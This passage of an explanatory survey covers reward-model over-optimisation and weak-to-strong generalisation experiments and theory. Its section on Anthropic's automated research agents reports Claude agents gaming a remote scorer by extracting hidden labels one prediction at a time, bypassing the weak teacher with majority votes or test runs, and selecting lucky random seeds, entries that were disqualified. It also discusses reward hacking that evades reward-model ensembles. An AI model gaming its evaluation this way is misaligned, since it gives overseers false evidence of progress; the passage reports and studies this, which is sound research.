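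Such reversals can also happen without exploited errors. A reward model may rank every answer correctly but give them all nearly the same score, which leaves reinforcement learning with only a weak signal to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model of this kind can be arbitrarily slow, so a less accurate one can produce better results in the same time. In best-of-n, however, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. More accurate reward models are also usually harder to exploit.

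*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers is what counts, because optimisation leads there. The judge fooled by the trick was wrong about only one answer in 1,000, but it ranked all of those answers at the top.

### Stopping early, using several judges and collecting fresh labels

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before true quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality in best-of-n either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of cases can therefore find the best n fairly easily. But developers use reward models mainly where true quality is hard to measure.

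Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the policy learned the rubric's requirements. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training score gave no sign of the peak. This method would not detect a problem that the rubric itself had missed.

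Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them rate it highly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), scoring each answer by its lowest rating eliminated the decline in best-of-n, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Eliminating it in reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found forms of reward hacking that survived because all the reward models made similar errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when scores are averaged, independent errors cancel as the number of reward models grows, and the policy approaches the one that the shared errors would produce.

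A single reward model can also be made more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts points from answers unlike those the reward model usually receives. In its experiments, answer quality kept improving as the number of candidates grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. The penalty has to be moderate, because an excellent answer may also be unusual.

Fresh labels address unfamiliar answers more directly. After some training, people compare the policy's new answers, and developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add b × d × log k to the gold score, if a and b stay the same in every round. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to about 3.2.

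Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of training with a small policy and a larger reward model in place of human labellers. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but some over-optimisation remained and the improvements shrank after the third. The best results came from keeping all earlier comparisons and restarting the policy from its original state each round, because a policy that had learned to exploit its reward model often failed to recover.

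The labeller in that experiment also defined which answers were correct, so every new label was correct. People would correct the model this reliably only when they could see the mistake, for example if the policy had started padding its answers.

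## Experiments in which weak models teach stronger ones

People may miss a subtle flaw in a program written by a model that understands the code better than they do, and when they do, collecting more labels only repeats the mistake. Burns and colleagues wanted to know what a capable model learns from labellers who make such mistakes. In 2023, language models were not far enough ahead of people to test this directly, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

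### A small model in the human's place

The experiment has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of the examples for a task, using the correct answers. This model becomes the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

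The test scores of these three models give the PGR. All of them came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a tweet. They turned every item into a yes/no question and balanced the answers, so that guessing would score 50%. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best next move. For reward modelling, they used replies and human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

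| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

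Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, although nothing in the labels showed where the teacher was wrong. This is likely because of what the student already knows. A large pretrained model has probably learned what makes a film review favourable, and that idea fits most of the teacher's labels. The teacher's errors don't fit any idea the student knows as well, so the student needs many more examples to learn them.

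EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, describes this in terms of probability. The labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's habits than for the truth, but the student initially gives the truth a higher probability. Similarly, the ideal learner needed about 1,400 questions before adopting the rule "reverse the double negatives".

Reward modelling had the worst results overall, and it is the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that RLHF may work poorly on superhuman models unless the methods improve.

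### Letting the student disagree

The researchers' most successful improvement was a change to the loss. In the language tasks the teacher gives probabilities, such as a 30% chance of "yes", and ordinary training pulls the student towards that number. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture instead:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own verdict.

The student's verdict counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and α is its weight. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student first learns the task from the teacher, before its own verdicts carry much weight.

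Take a question where the teacher gives "yes" a 30% chance but a large student leans towards "yes". Late in training, the target is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825,

so training now supports the student's answer. If the student had leaned towards "no", the target would have been 0.075.

A student that agrees with the teacher still has a lower loss on this question, 0.27 nats against at least 0.46 for one that disagrees. So the ceiling argument is still right about which model has the lowest loss. But gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, and there is no longer a path from the student's answer to the teacher's along which the loss keeps falling.

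With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A GPT-4 model taught by a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training, perhaps because their own predictions were less worth reinforcing. The method also relies on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

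EleutherAI found much less benefit from the confidence loss when Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) taught Llama 3 (8 billion). The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets that left it room to improve. Adding the confidence loss helped on 16 of the 21, but the average gain could have been due to chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with OpenAI's experiments, where the confidence loss did little for models of about this size.

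EleutherAI tried other ways of relying more on the student's knowledge. In one, the student relabelled its own training questions and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. In others, EleutherAI fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activity and used these classifiers to replace the teacher's labels or to discard the most doubtful tenth of them. None of these methods consistently helped. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, though it warns that larger models could behave differently.

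In chess, ordinary training worked fairly well when the student was only a little larger than the teacher, so Burns and colleagues replaced one big step with three smaller ones. The teacher labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, that model labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, and that one labelled new puzzles for the final student. This method is called bootstrapping, but it is different from the judgemental bootstrapping studied by psychologists. With it, accuracy kept rising as the final student got larger, whereas before it had levelled off. Bootstrapping gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling, where big steps had been no worse than small ones.

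For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, good and bad alike, and only then taught it preferences. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned more from them than a weak teacher could have provided.

### Which mistakes the student copies

With unlimited data, a student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Real students move towards this result as they train. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. The student was learning a pattern in the teacher's mistakes, not just memorising labels, since it had seen each example at most once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR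 by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

On questions the teacher got wrong, larger students nevertheless gave the teacher's answer less often than smaller ones did. According to the third step of the ceiling argument, a larger model should match the signal more closely, errors included, because it has more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when data is limited.

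The researchers tested this explanation by making the errors easier or harder to copy. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the internal measurements available to the student, so the student could in principle reproduce every answer. The student was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became far more accurate than its labels. In another experiment, they put all the mistakes on the longest questions, and the student learned this pattern much faster than it had learned a real teacher's errors.

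The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The student had the same knowledge as before, but it could now lower its loss by copying the teacher's verdict from the question.

The ceiling therefore depends on both whether the errors have a pattern and how easily the particular student can predict them. One way around the problem is to avoid having the student copy a weak model's answers. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes two weak models, one better at the task than the other, and applies the difference between them to the student's own starting model. It then uses the resulting model as the teacher.

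### Preference labels from a very small model

The poor results on reward modelling raise the question of how reliable the ground truth was, since it consisted of human preferences and people make mistakes when they compare replies. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) tested whether a small model's preferences are any worse to learn from than human ones.

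In one experiment, researchers trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on half of a public set of human comparisons and had it label the other half. They then trained larger students on either its labels or the human labels for the same pairs, and a separate reward model scored the students' answers. A student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with the small model's labels and 4.63 with the human labels. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 6.91 with the small model's labels and 6.69 with the human labels. When GPT-4 compared the answers, students trained on the two sets of labels performed about equally well.

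The small model, OPT-125M, agreed with the human raters on only 60.6% of pairs. Where they disagreed, the scoring model rated the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time, so by that standard the humans were right only slightly more often. OPT-125M was in effect a model of the raters, like the formulas psychologists fitted to clinicians' judgements, and it may have averaged out some of the raters' errors.

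The quality of the labels may not have mattered much in this set-up. A student trained only on pairs where the small model contradicted the humans still gained 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 for a student trained on all the small model's labels. But Tao and Li measured these gains relative to a student without any fine-tuning, and each student had learned to imitate the chosen replies before learning from the comparisons. Much of the gain could come from simply learning to answer like an assistant. This might also explain why supervisors ranging from OPT-125M to GPT-4 produced such similar scores, between 4.52 and 4.91.

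Tao and Li argue that accuracy on noisy human preferences is a questionable measure, and that OpenAI's results were therefore too pessimistic. But random noise in the test labels would not lower the PGR, which is a ratio of two differences in accuracy. If a random tenth of the labels were wrong, both differences would shrink by a fifth and the ratio would stay the same. Systematic errors in the human labels could change the ratio.

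The low PGR is also not entirely bad, because if the teacher stands for people and the task is to learn what people want, a student that reproduces the teacher's preferences is partly doing its job. The student fails where people would have chosen differently if they had understood the options. OpenAI's small teachers were only a rough stand-in for people in that situation, because they lacked ability but may not have had the right aims to begin with.

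### Two differences from supervising a superhuman model

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, whereas the students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. A superhuman model might therefore easily become the human simulator of the vault example, and the experiment that put the teacher's verdict in the question shows how badly learning can go when copying is easy. The work on sycophancy gives this worry some support, since it found that pretrained models already tend to follow a user's stated opinion.

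The other difference is where the student's knowledge comes from. Text written by people contains many answers to science questions, arguments about ethics and descriptions of good chess moves. A student trained on this text may need little more than a hint about which task to do. Nobody has written down the answers that only a superhuman model could find, so such a model might hold that knowledge in a form that is harder to draw out.

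One experiment used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. A simple classifier trained on DINO's internal activity with AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and one trained with correct labels reached 74.9%. The performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between AlexNet's 56.6% and the 74.9% that was closed using AlexNet's labels, was therefore 0.42.

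DINO had never seen the right answers in any form, so its results are good evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining on human answers. But the differences between a corgi and a beagle are visible in ordinary photographs, and a model's training data may not show as clearly whether a piece of code serves its user's intentions.

### What the student could do without a teacher

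PGR compares the student with its teacher, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the student worse than it was before. In chess, some students with very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning, though they may still have outperformed their teachers.

When Burns and colleagues put five examples with the teacher's labels into the prompt for language tasks, the largest students did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of labels, or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did best. The five-example result suggests that the teacher mainly showed the students which task to do, as the researchers had hoped. If so, the results are also easier to obtain on familiar questions.

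*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures progress from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's. On a group of multiple-choice tests, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters scored 52.6%. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 79.4% before any teaching, 86.0% after learning from the teacher's labels, and 87.0% when it learned from correct labels instead. By OpenAI's formula, the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.78, and teaching raises it to 0.97. Measured from the untrained student's score, the teacher's labels produced 87% of the gain that correct labels did.

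Their method tries to identify the labels that are probably right and train only on those.

1. The teacher answers questions from a dataset with known answers.
2. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether an answer is right.
3. The teacher answers new questions, and the trust function scores each answer.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

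On the multiple-choice tests, 98% of the selected labels were correct. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 87.1%, no different from training on correct labels.

In a chess experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a student the same size as its teacher did better when trained on a selection of the teacher's answers than on correct answers. The teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. The student solved 44.1% after training on the selected answers and 39.9% after training on the same number of puzzles with correct answers. When the researchers corrected the few selected answers that didn't match the official solution, the student solved 43.6%, so the advantage came mainly from which puzzles it trained on. The selection favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone did not explain the gain for the larger students.

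They also tried OpenAI's idea of a chain, in which each student teaches the next. The final student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 46.1% for a student of the same size taught directly by an 8-billion-parameter model. Results were weaker for OLMo 2, another family of models, where a 13-billion-parameter student solved 41.5% with selected labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

A trust function has to be trained on correct answers. It worked on new datasets with the same kind of question, but became less reliable when the kind of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. To use one on work they could not check, people would need similar work that they could check to train it on.

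Training on easy cases may not prepare a model for hard ones, even when the labels are correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the right answers to chess puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, however, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

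### Claude agents look for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and Qwen3 with 4 billion as the student. The task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

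Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. Each had its own computing environment and a different broad direction to explore, such as reweighting the data. They could run experiments, write code and share findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. When the agents weren't given separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

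One of the methods they found, EM Posterior, reached 0.78. It treats the teacher's labels as unreliable and estimates how likely each one is to be correct.

1. The untrained student compares each pair of replies several times, with different wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders. Its average leaning gives a first estimate of the probability that reply A is better.
2. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on different sorts of pair. It considers how confident the teacher was, how strongly the student leaned, whether that leaning changed with the wording, and whether the two agreed. Without seeing any correct answers, it chooses the error rates that best account for the teacher's labels, given the student's estimates.
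3. Bayes' rule combines the student's estimate with the teacher's label to give a new probability.
4. The student trains on these new probabilities.
5. The trained student's predictions replace the first estimates, and the method recalculates the teacher's reliability and the labels. It does this twice.

Say the student gives A a 30% chance of being better, and the teacher picks A. On pairs like this, the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The new probability that A is better is

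0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43,

so the method overrules the teacher and gives B the better odds. If the teacher picked A 90% of the time when A was better and only 10% when B was, the same calculation would give 0.79, and the teacher's label would stand. The confidence loss gives the student's opinion the same weight on every question, whereas this method gives it more weight where the teacher seems unreliable.

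The method can correct labels only if the student already has some grasp of the task, because it depends on the student's first estimates being informative. If those estimates consistently favor the wrong answer, the calculation will attribute disagreements to errors by the teacher.

The researchers tested whether two of the agents' ideas also worked in mathematics and programming, where the models had to judge whether a solution was right. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary, reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the most effective method. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the student's untrained judgement was much poorer.

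A further test used Claude Sonnet 4 and the system Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The score on held-out comparisons rose by only 0.5 points, within the noise. According to the technical post, the student's leanings on these comparisons were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited its opinion badly, because they asked it to choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first. According to Anthropic's summary, this test used the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies the method as EM Posterior, so the method that achieved the 0.97 has apparently not been tested at that scale.

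### The scorer that held the answers

The agents had no correct answers in their own environments, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote scorer that had the answers and returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

Repeated scoring can raise the best result by luck alone. If 100 versions of a method are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the best one will look about 3.8 points better than it is. When the gap between the teacher and the fully trained student is 15 points, that luck adds 0.25 to the PGR. This is the winner's curse again, applied to research methods instead of answers. Some agents did something similar on purpose by training models from many random starting points, keeping the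 one that scored best and using it to train the next generation.

Other tricks bypassed the teacher altogether:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and used that as its rule.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to find out whether they worked. They also grouped programs by which model had written them, since some models were right more often.
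- Some agents recovered hidden labels from the scorer by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose or fell.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions did not help much, because the agents rationed their attempts and the same tricks reappeared unless the limit was as low as around ten for the whole search. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

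Luck and cheating probably don't explain the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97, because the best method also did well on mathematics and beat the human-tuned methods on code. The researchers kept the methods fixed for those tests but allowed new settings. So agents with access to ground truth can find methods that also work on some other tasks with small models.

Someone supervising a model whose answers humans can't reliably judge has no such scorer. They could still develop a method on questions with known answers, then apply it where the answers are unknown. That plan depends on the method working just as well on a new model and a new kind of question. The trial on Sonnet 4 is the study's closest test of this. It showed no clear benefit, but it covered only one method and one way of asking for the student's opinion, which is too little to settle the matter. EleutherAI had reached a similar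 view from its uneven results across datasets. Even if a student does improve on its teacher, confirming this requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

OpenAI's researchers also used the correct answers during development, checking their methods against them many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. Gains on those tasks are therefore better evidence that a method transfers than gains on the tasks used to tune it, although the held-out models and tasks closely resembled the rest.

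Anthropic's later work with research agents separated the search for methods from the final test more carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents tried to reduce faults such as deception, and a separate evaluator withheld some of the data from them. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on withheld tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. The agents were again improving benchmark scores, so the result applies to faults that researchers already know how to measure.

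## Why a student can outdo its teacher in theory

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments were trained only to copy their teachers' answers, yet nearly all of them scored higher than their teachers. A student that copied perfectly would have scored the same as its teacher. The students that scored higher must therefore have disagreed with their teachers, and mainly where the teachers were wrong, because disagreeing with a correct answer lowers the score.

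Since 2024, theorists have found several reasons why a student can outdo its teacher. Most of their proofs are about linear models, which are far simpler than language models. A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. For such models, theorists can calculate exactly what a student will learn.

### Mistakes that do not fit

Suppose the true answer is always twice the input, and the student can learn only rules of the form "multiply the input by k". For the inputs 1 and 2, the true answers are 2 and 4, but the teacher gives 3 and 4. No value of k fits both of the teacher's answers. The closest fit is k = 2.2, so the student answers 2.2 and 4.4.

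- The teacher's average squared error is (1² + 0²) / 2 = 0.5.
- The average squared disagreement between student and teacher is (0.8² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.4.
- The student's average squared error is (0.2² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.1.

The student's error equals exactly the teacher's error minus the disagreement between student and teacher. The student was never trained on true answers, but it could only learn rules of the right kind, and most of the teacher's error did not fit any of those rules.

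Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

They call the disagreement the misfit. Their theorem has three conditions. The functions the student can learn must form a convex set, which means blending any two of them in any proportion gives another function in the set. The set must contain the true function. Finally, training must find the function in the set closest to the teacher.

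The proof treats each function as a point in space. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the two functions' outputs.

1. Training picks the point in the student's set that is nearest to the teacher.
2. The truth is also in the set. Because the set is convex, so is the whole straight line from the student to the truth.
3. Consider the angle at the student between the line to the teacher and the line to the truth. If it were less than 90°, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. But the student is already as close as it can get, so the angle is at least 90°.
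4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of the side opposite a right angle equals the sum of the squares of the other two sides, and it is larger than that sum if the angle is wider. Here the opposite side runs from the teacher to the truth, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the disagreement.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student fits the labels perfectly, the disagreement is zero and there is no guaranteed gain, because the student gives the teacher's answers. A more flexible student can therefore do worse. One that could learn any pair of numbers would have learned the teacher's 3 and 4. Developers cannot increase the guaranteed gain by training carelessly, because the theorem covers only the disagreement that remains after the best possible fit.

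The convexity condition holds when developers freeze a pretrained network and train only its final linear layer. It generally fails when they adjust the whole network, as they usually do with language models. If the truth lies slightly outside the student's set, so that the student's best available function has an average squared error of ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε. An ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1, which could cancel a guaranteed gain of 0.05. In experiments on artificial data, Charikar and colleagues found that the actual gain closely matched the disagreement, even when the truth was not exactly in the student's set.

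### Treating similar cases alike

The misfit bound applies to predicting numbers. For sorting cases into categories, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) attributes a student's improvement to its tendency to give similar cases the same answer.

Their example is a very crude teacher that classifies film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by using the same two words. It then repeats the teacher's mistakes and has no basis for classifying a review that contains neither word. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of meaning cannot copy the rule as easily, because the representation places a review close to its paraphrases, whichever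 words they use.

This can produce two kinds of improvement. In pseudolabel correction, the student correctly labels some cases the teacher got wrong (a pseudolabel is a label that comes from another model or a rule, not from the truth). In coverage expansion, the student does well on cases the teacher did not label.

Both depend on a property that Lang and colleagues call expansion, which roughly means that cases with a wrong label or no label have many neighbours with correct labels. For example, if a student treats each double negative and its plain paraphrases as the same question, it cannot copy the supervisor's misreading of double negatives without also getting the paraphrases wrong. If the paraphrases are more common in the training data, the correct answer has a lower loss than the supervisor's mistake.

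For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, one version of the theorem is

student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 1.5c),

where α is the teacher's error rate and c measures expansion. A c of 0.85 means that any large group containing, for example, 60% of the correctly labelled cases has neighbours among at least 51% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem also requires the disagreement to be fairly small, and it adds a further term if the student sometimes treats neighbours differently.

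Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, with paraphrases written by language models. Among truly negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, the student disagreed with the rule 12% of the time, and c was about 0.85. From the two percentages alone, the student's error could have been as high as 23%. The formula above lowers that limit to 9%, and a tighter version lowers it to 5%. The student's actual error was 4% in the worst of five training runs.

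On truly positive reviews, however, c was only about 0.5, and the student did slightly worse than the rule, with an error of 35% compared with 33%. The student was wrong on 16% of the negative reviews the rule had left unlabelled and 29% of the positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Penalties on large weights

Regularisation can also stop a student from copying its teacher's mistakes. The simplest form, ridge regression, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pushes every weight towards zero.

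Suppose the true weights and the random errors in the teacher's estimates of them both have an average square of 1. A student with a penalty of λ = 1, plenty of labels and independent inputs learns weights half the size of the teacher's. This cuts the random errors' contribution to the average squared error from 1 to 0.25, but shrinking the true weights adds 0.25, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5. If the teacher had already halved its own estimates, halving them again would raise the error from 0.5 to about 0.63.

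*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes when a student can outdo its teacher if both models have many weights and limited data. The best regularization penalty for the teacher is the variance of the noise in its training labels, multiplied by its number of weights and divided by its number of training examples. With a noise variance of 1, 500 weights and 2,000 examples, that is 0.25. A student trained with the same kind of penalty cannot beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best value.

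If the teacher's penalty is too low, whether the student can beat the teacher depends on how many labels the student gets. A student with more labels than weights can always do so if its own penalty is small enough. A student with fewer labels than weights needs a penalty within a middle range, and sometimes no penalty works. These gains only make up for the teacher's poor training, because the student removes noise that a better-trained teacher would not have passed on.

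A student needs some knowledge of its own to beat a well-trained teacher. Moniri and Hassani model pretraining as a lighter penalty on weights that point in a direction already learned to be useful. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, the student can beat even a teacher trained with the ideal penalty.

They also consider tasks that combine an easy skill with a hard one, such as holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The teacher can pass on vocabulary and grammar, the easy skill, while the student has already learned to reason, the hard one, during pretraining. They prove that one training step on the teacher's labels gives the student some of the easy skill without erasing the hard one, and warn that training for too long could erase it. The proof shows only that the network's weights reflect both skills, not that its answers are more accurate.

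### Stopping before the mistakes arrive

Early stopping can work like a penalty, since gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others. In an idealised version, the share of a pattern that the student has learned after time t is

1 − e^(−vt),

where v is how much the pattern varies from one training case to the next. Suppose the truth depends on a pattern with v = 1, while the teacher's mistakes follow patterns with v = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the mistakes. By t = 500, it has learned 99% of the mistakes as well.

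Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that a student can outdo its teacher without being as capable as GPT-4. They studied small networks whose first layer computes fixed random features of the input, so training adjusts only how the network combines them. A teacher with few features labelled the data for a student with many more. The student could beat the teacher if training stopped early, but it copied the teacher's mistakes if training went on too long.

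They also proved that the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. The student's error could therefore be as low as 0.0075 if the teacher's is 0.1, but no lower than 0.48 if the teacher's is 0.8. This limit does not cover students that start from a pretrained predictor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) proves that a student that stops training early can reach an error proportional to the square of the teacher's, and identifies conditions under which the student does not improve.

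A very poor teacher can still be useful when the task is to choose a category. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) considers a teacher whose labels become almost indistinguishable from random guesses as the problem grows. Depending on the set-up, the student either learns the task or ends up guessing too. This does not contradict the limit for random features, because that limit concerns squared error and because Wu and Sahai's student has inputs better suited to the task than its teacher's.

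### A student with no advantage over its teacher

In all these results, the student has some advantage, such as better features, a better penalty or a well-timed stop. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved in September 2026 that a student can win without any of them. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Teacher and student are linear models with the same p weights. Each takes the smallest set of weights that fits its own data exactly, with no penalty and no early stopping.
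- The teacher learns from fewer than p examples, and their labels contain random noise.
- The student learns from m new inputs that the teacher has labelled, and m is also less than p.
- The inputs follow bell curves and vary more in some directions than in others. The variance in the i-th direction is i^(−α), with α between 1 and 1 + √2, or about 2.41.
- The true weights are random and do not favour any direction.

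The results describe average errors when p is very large. If m grows in proportion to p and α is at most 2, the student beats the teacher whenever m is below p. If α is above 2, m must also exceed a critical fraction of p. A fixed number of labels may not be enough as p grows, and no fixed number is enough when α is above 2 and the noise is low.

With fewer labels than weights, the student cannot recover everything its teacher learned. It recovers mostly the parts that lie in the directions where the inputs vary most, and under these conditions that can preserve more of the truth than of the teacher's errors. With at least as many labels as weights, the student reproduces the teacher exactly. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, the truth and the errors would shrink together, and the student could not outdo its teacher.

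In simulations with 400 weights, 200 examples for the teacher, an α of 2.2 and a noise variance of 0.5, the student began to outperform the teacher at about 38 labels, where the formulas had predicted about 34. When Zeinalpour and Najafi raised the noise variance to 2, the student did better than the teacher with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

In another version of this simple setup, the student and teacher each have their own random features. The student can then outdo its teacher only if it has more features, and either few enough labels or few enough features to filter out some of the teacher's errors. It therefore needs more capacity than the teacher in this version, but not in the earlier one.

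Zeinalpour and Najafi point to similar behaviour in language models. In a 2025 study, Busbridge and colleagues found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually drove the student's advantage towards zero. That fits the prediction that too many labels are harmful, but it doesn't show that the linear theory explains why.

### How closely the student stays tied to the teacher

The misfit bound guarantees a minimum gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a maximum. They measured error and disagreement with the KL divergence, and proved that

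student's error ≥ teacher's error − C × √disagreement,

where C is a positive constant. Training reduces the disagreement, so it also reduces the largest improvement the student can make. Because the theorem does not give a general value for C, it establishes this trade-off without saying how large the improvement could be in practice.

They proved a similar result for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, it is right 80% of the time. Suppose a teacher's confidence on yes/no questions is off by 20 percentage points on average, and the student and teacher disagree by an average of 0.01 nats. The theorem then implies that the student's confidence is still off by at least 10 points.

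In experiments with small language models and comparisons of harmless and harmful replies, students generally became more accurate as their teachers became more capable, but the students' calibration error first fell and then rose.

### Asking the student to answer again

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about fine-tuning directly on a weak teacher's labels. In their framework, a strong model has several "concepts", such as different personas, and the weak labels show which one to use. In one example, they told a small model, Falcon 7B, to answer questions like a pirate. It got the style right but named the wrong actor as the star of a film. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers like this and asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it replied in pirate style but gave no rhymes, although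 the original model had managed the task easily.

They model fine-tuning as fitting the weak labels while a force of strength η pulls the student back towards its original behaviour. If W is the weak model's squared error on the new task and O is the original strong model's, the fine-tuned student's error is at least

W / (1 + η)² + O × η² / (1 + η)².

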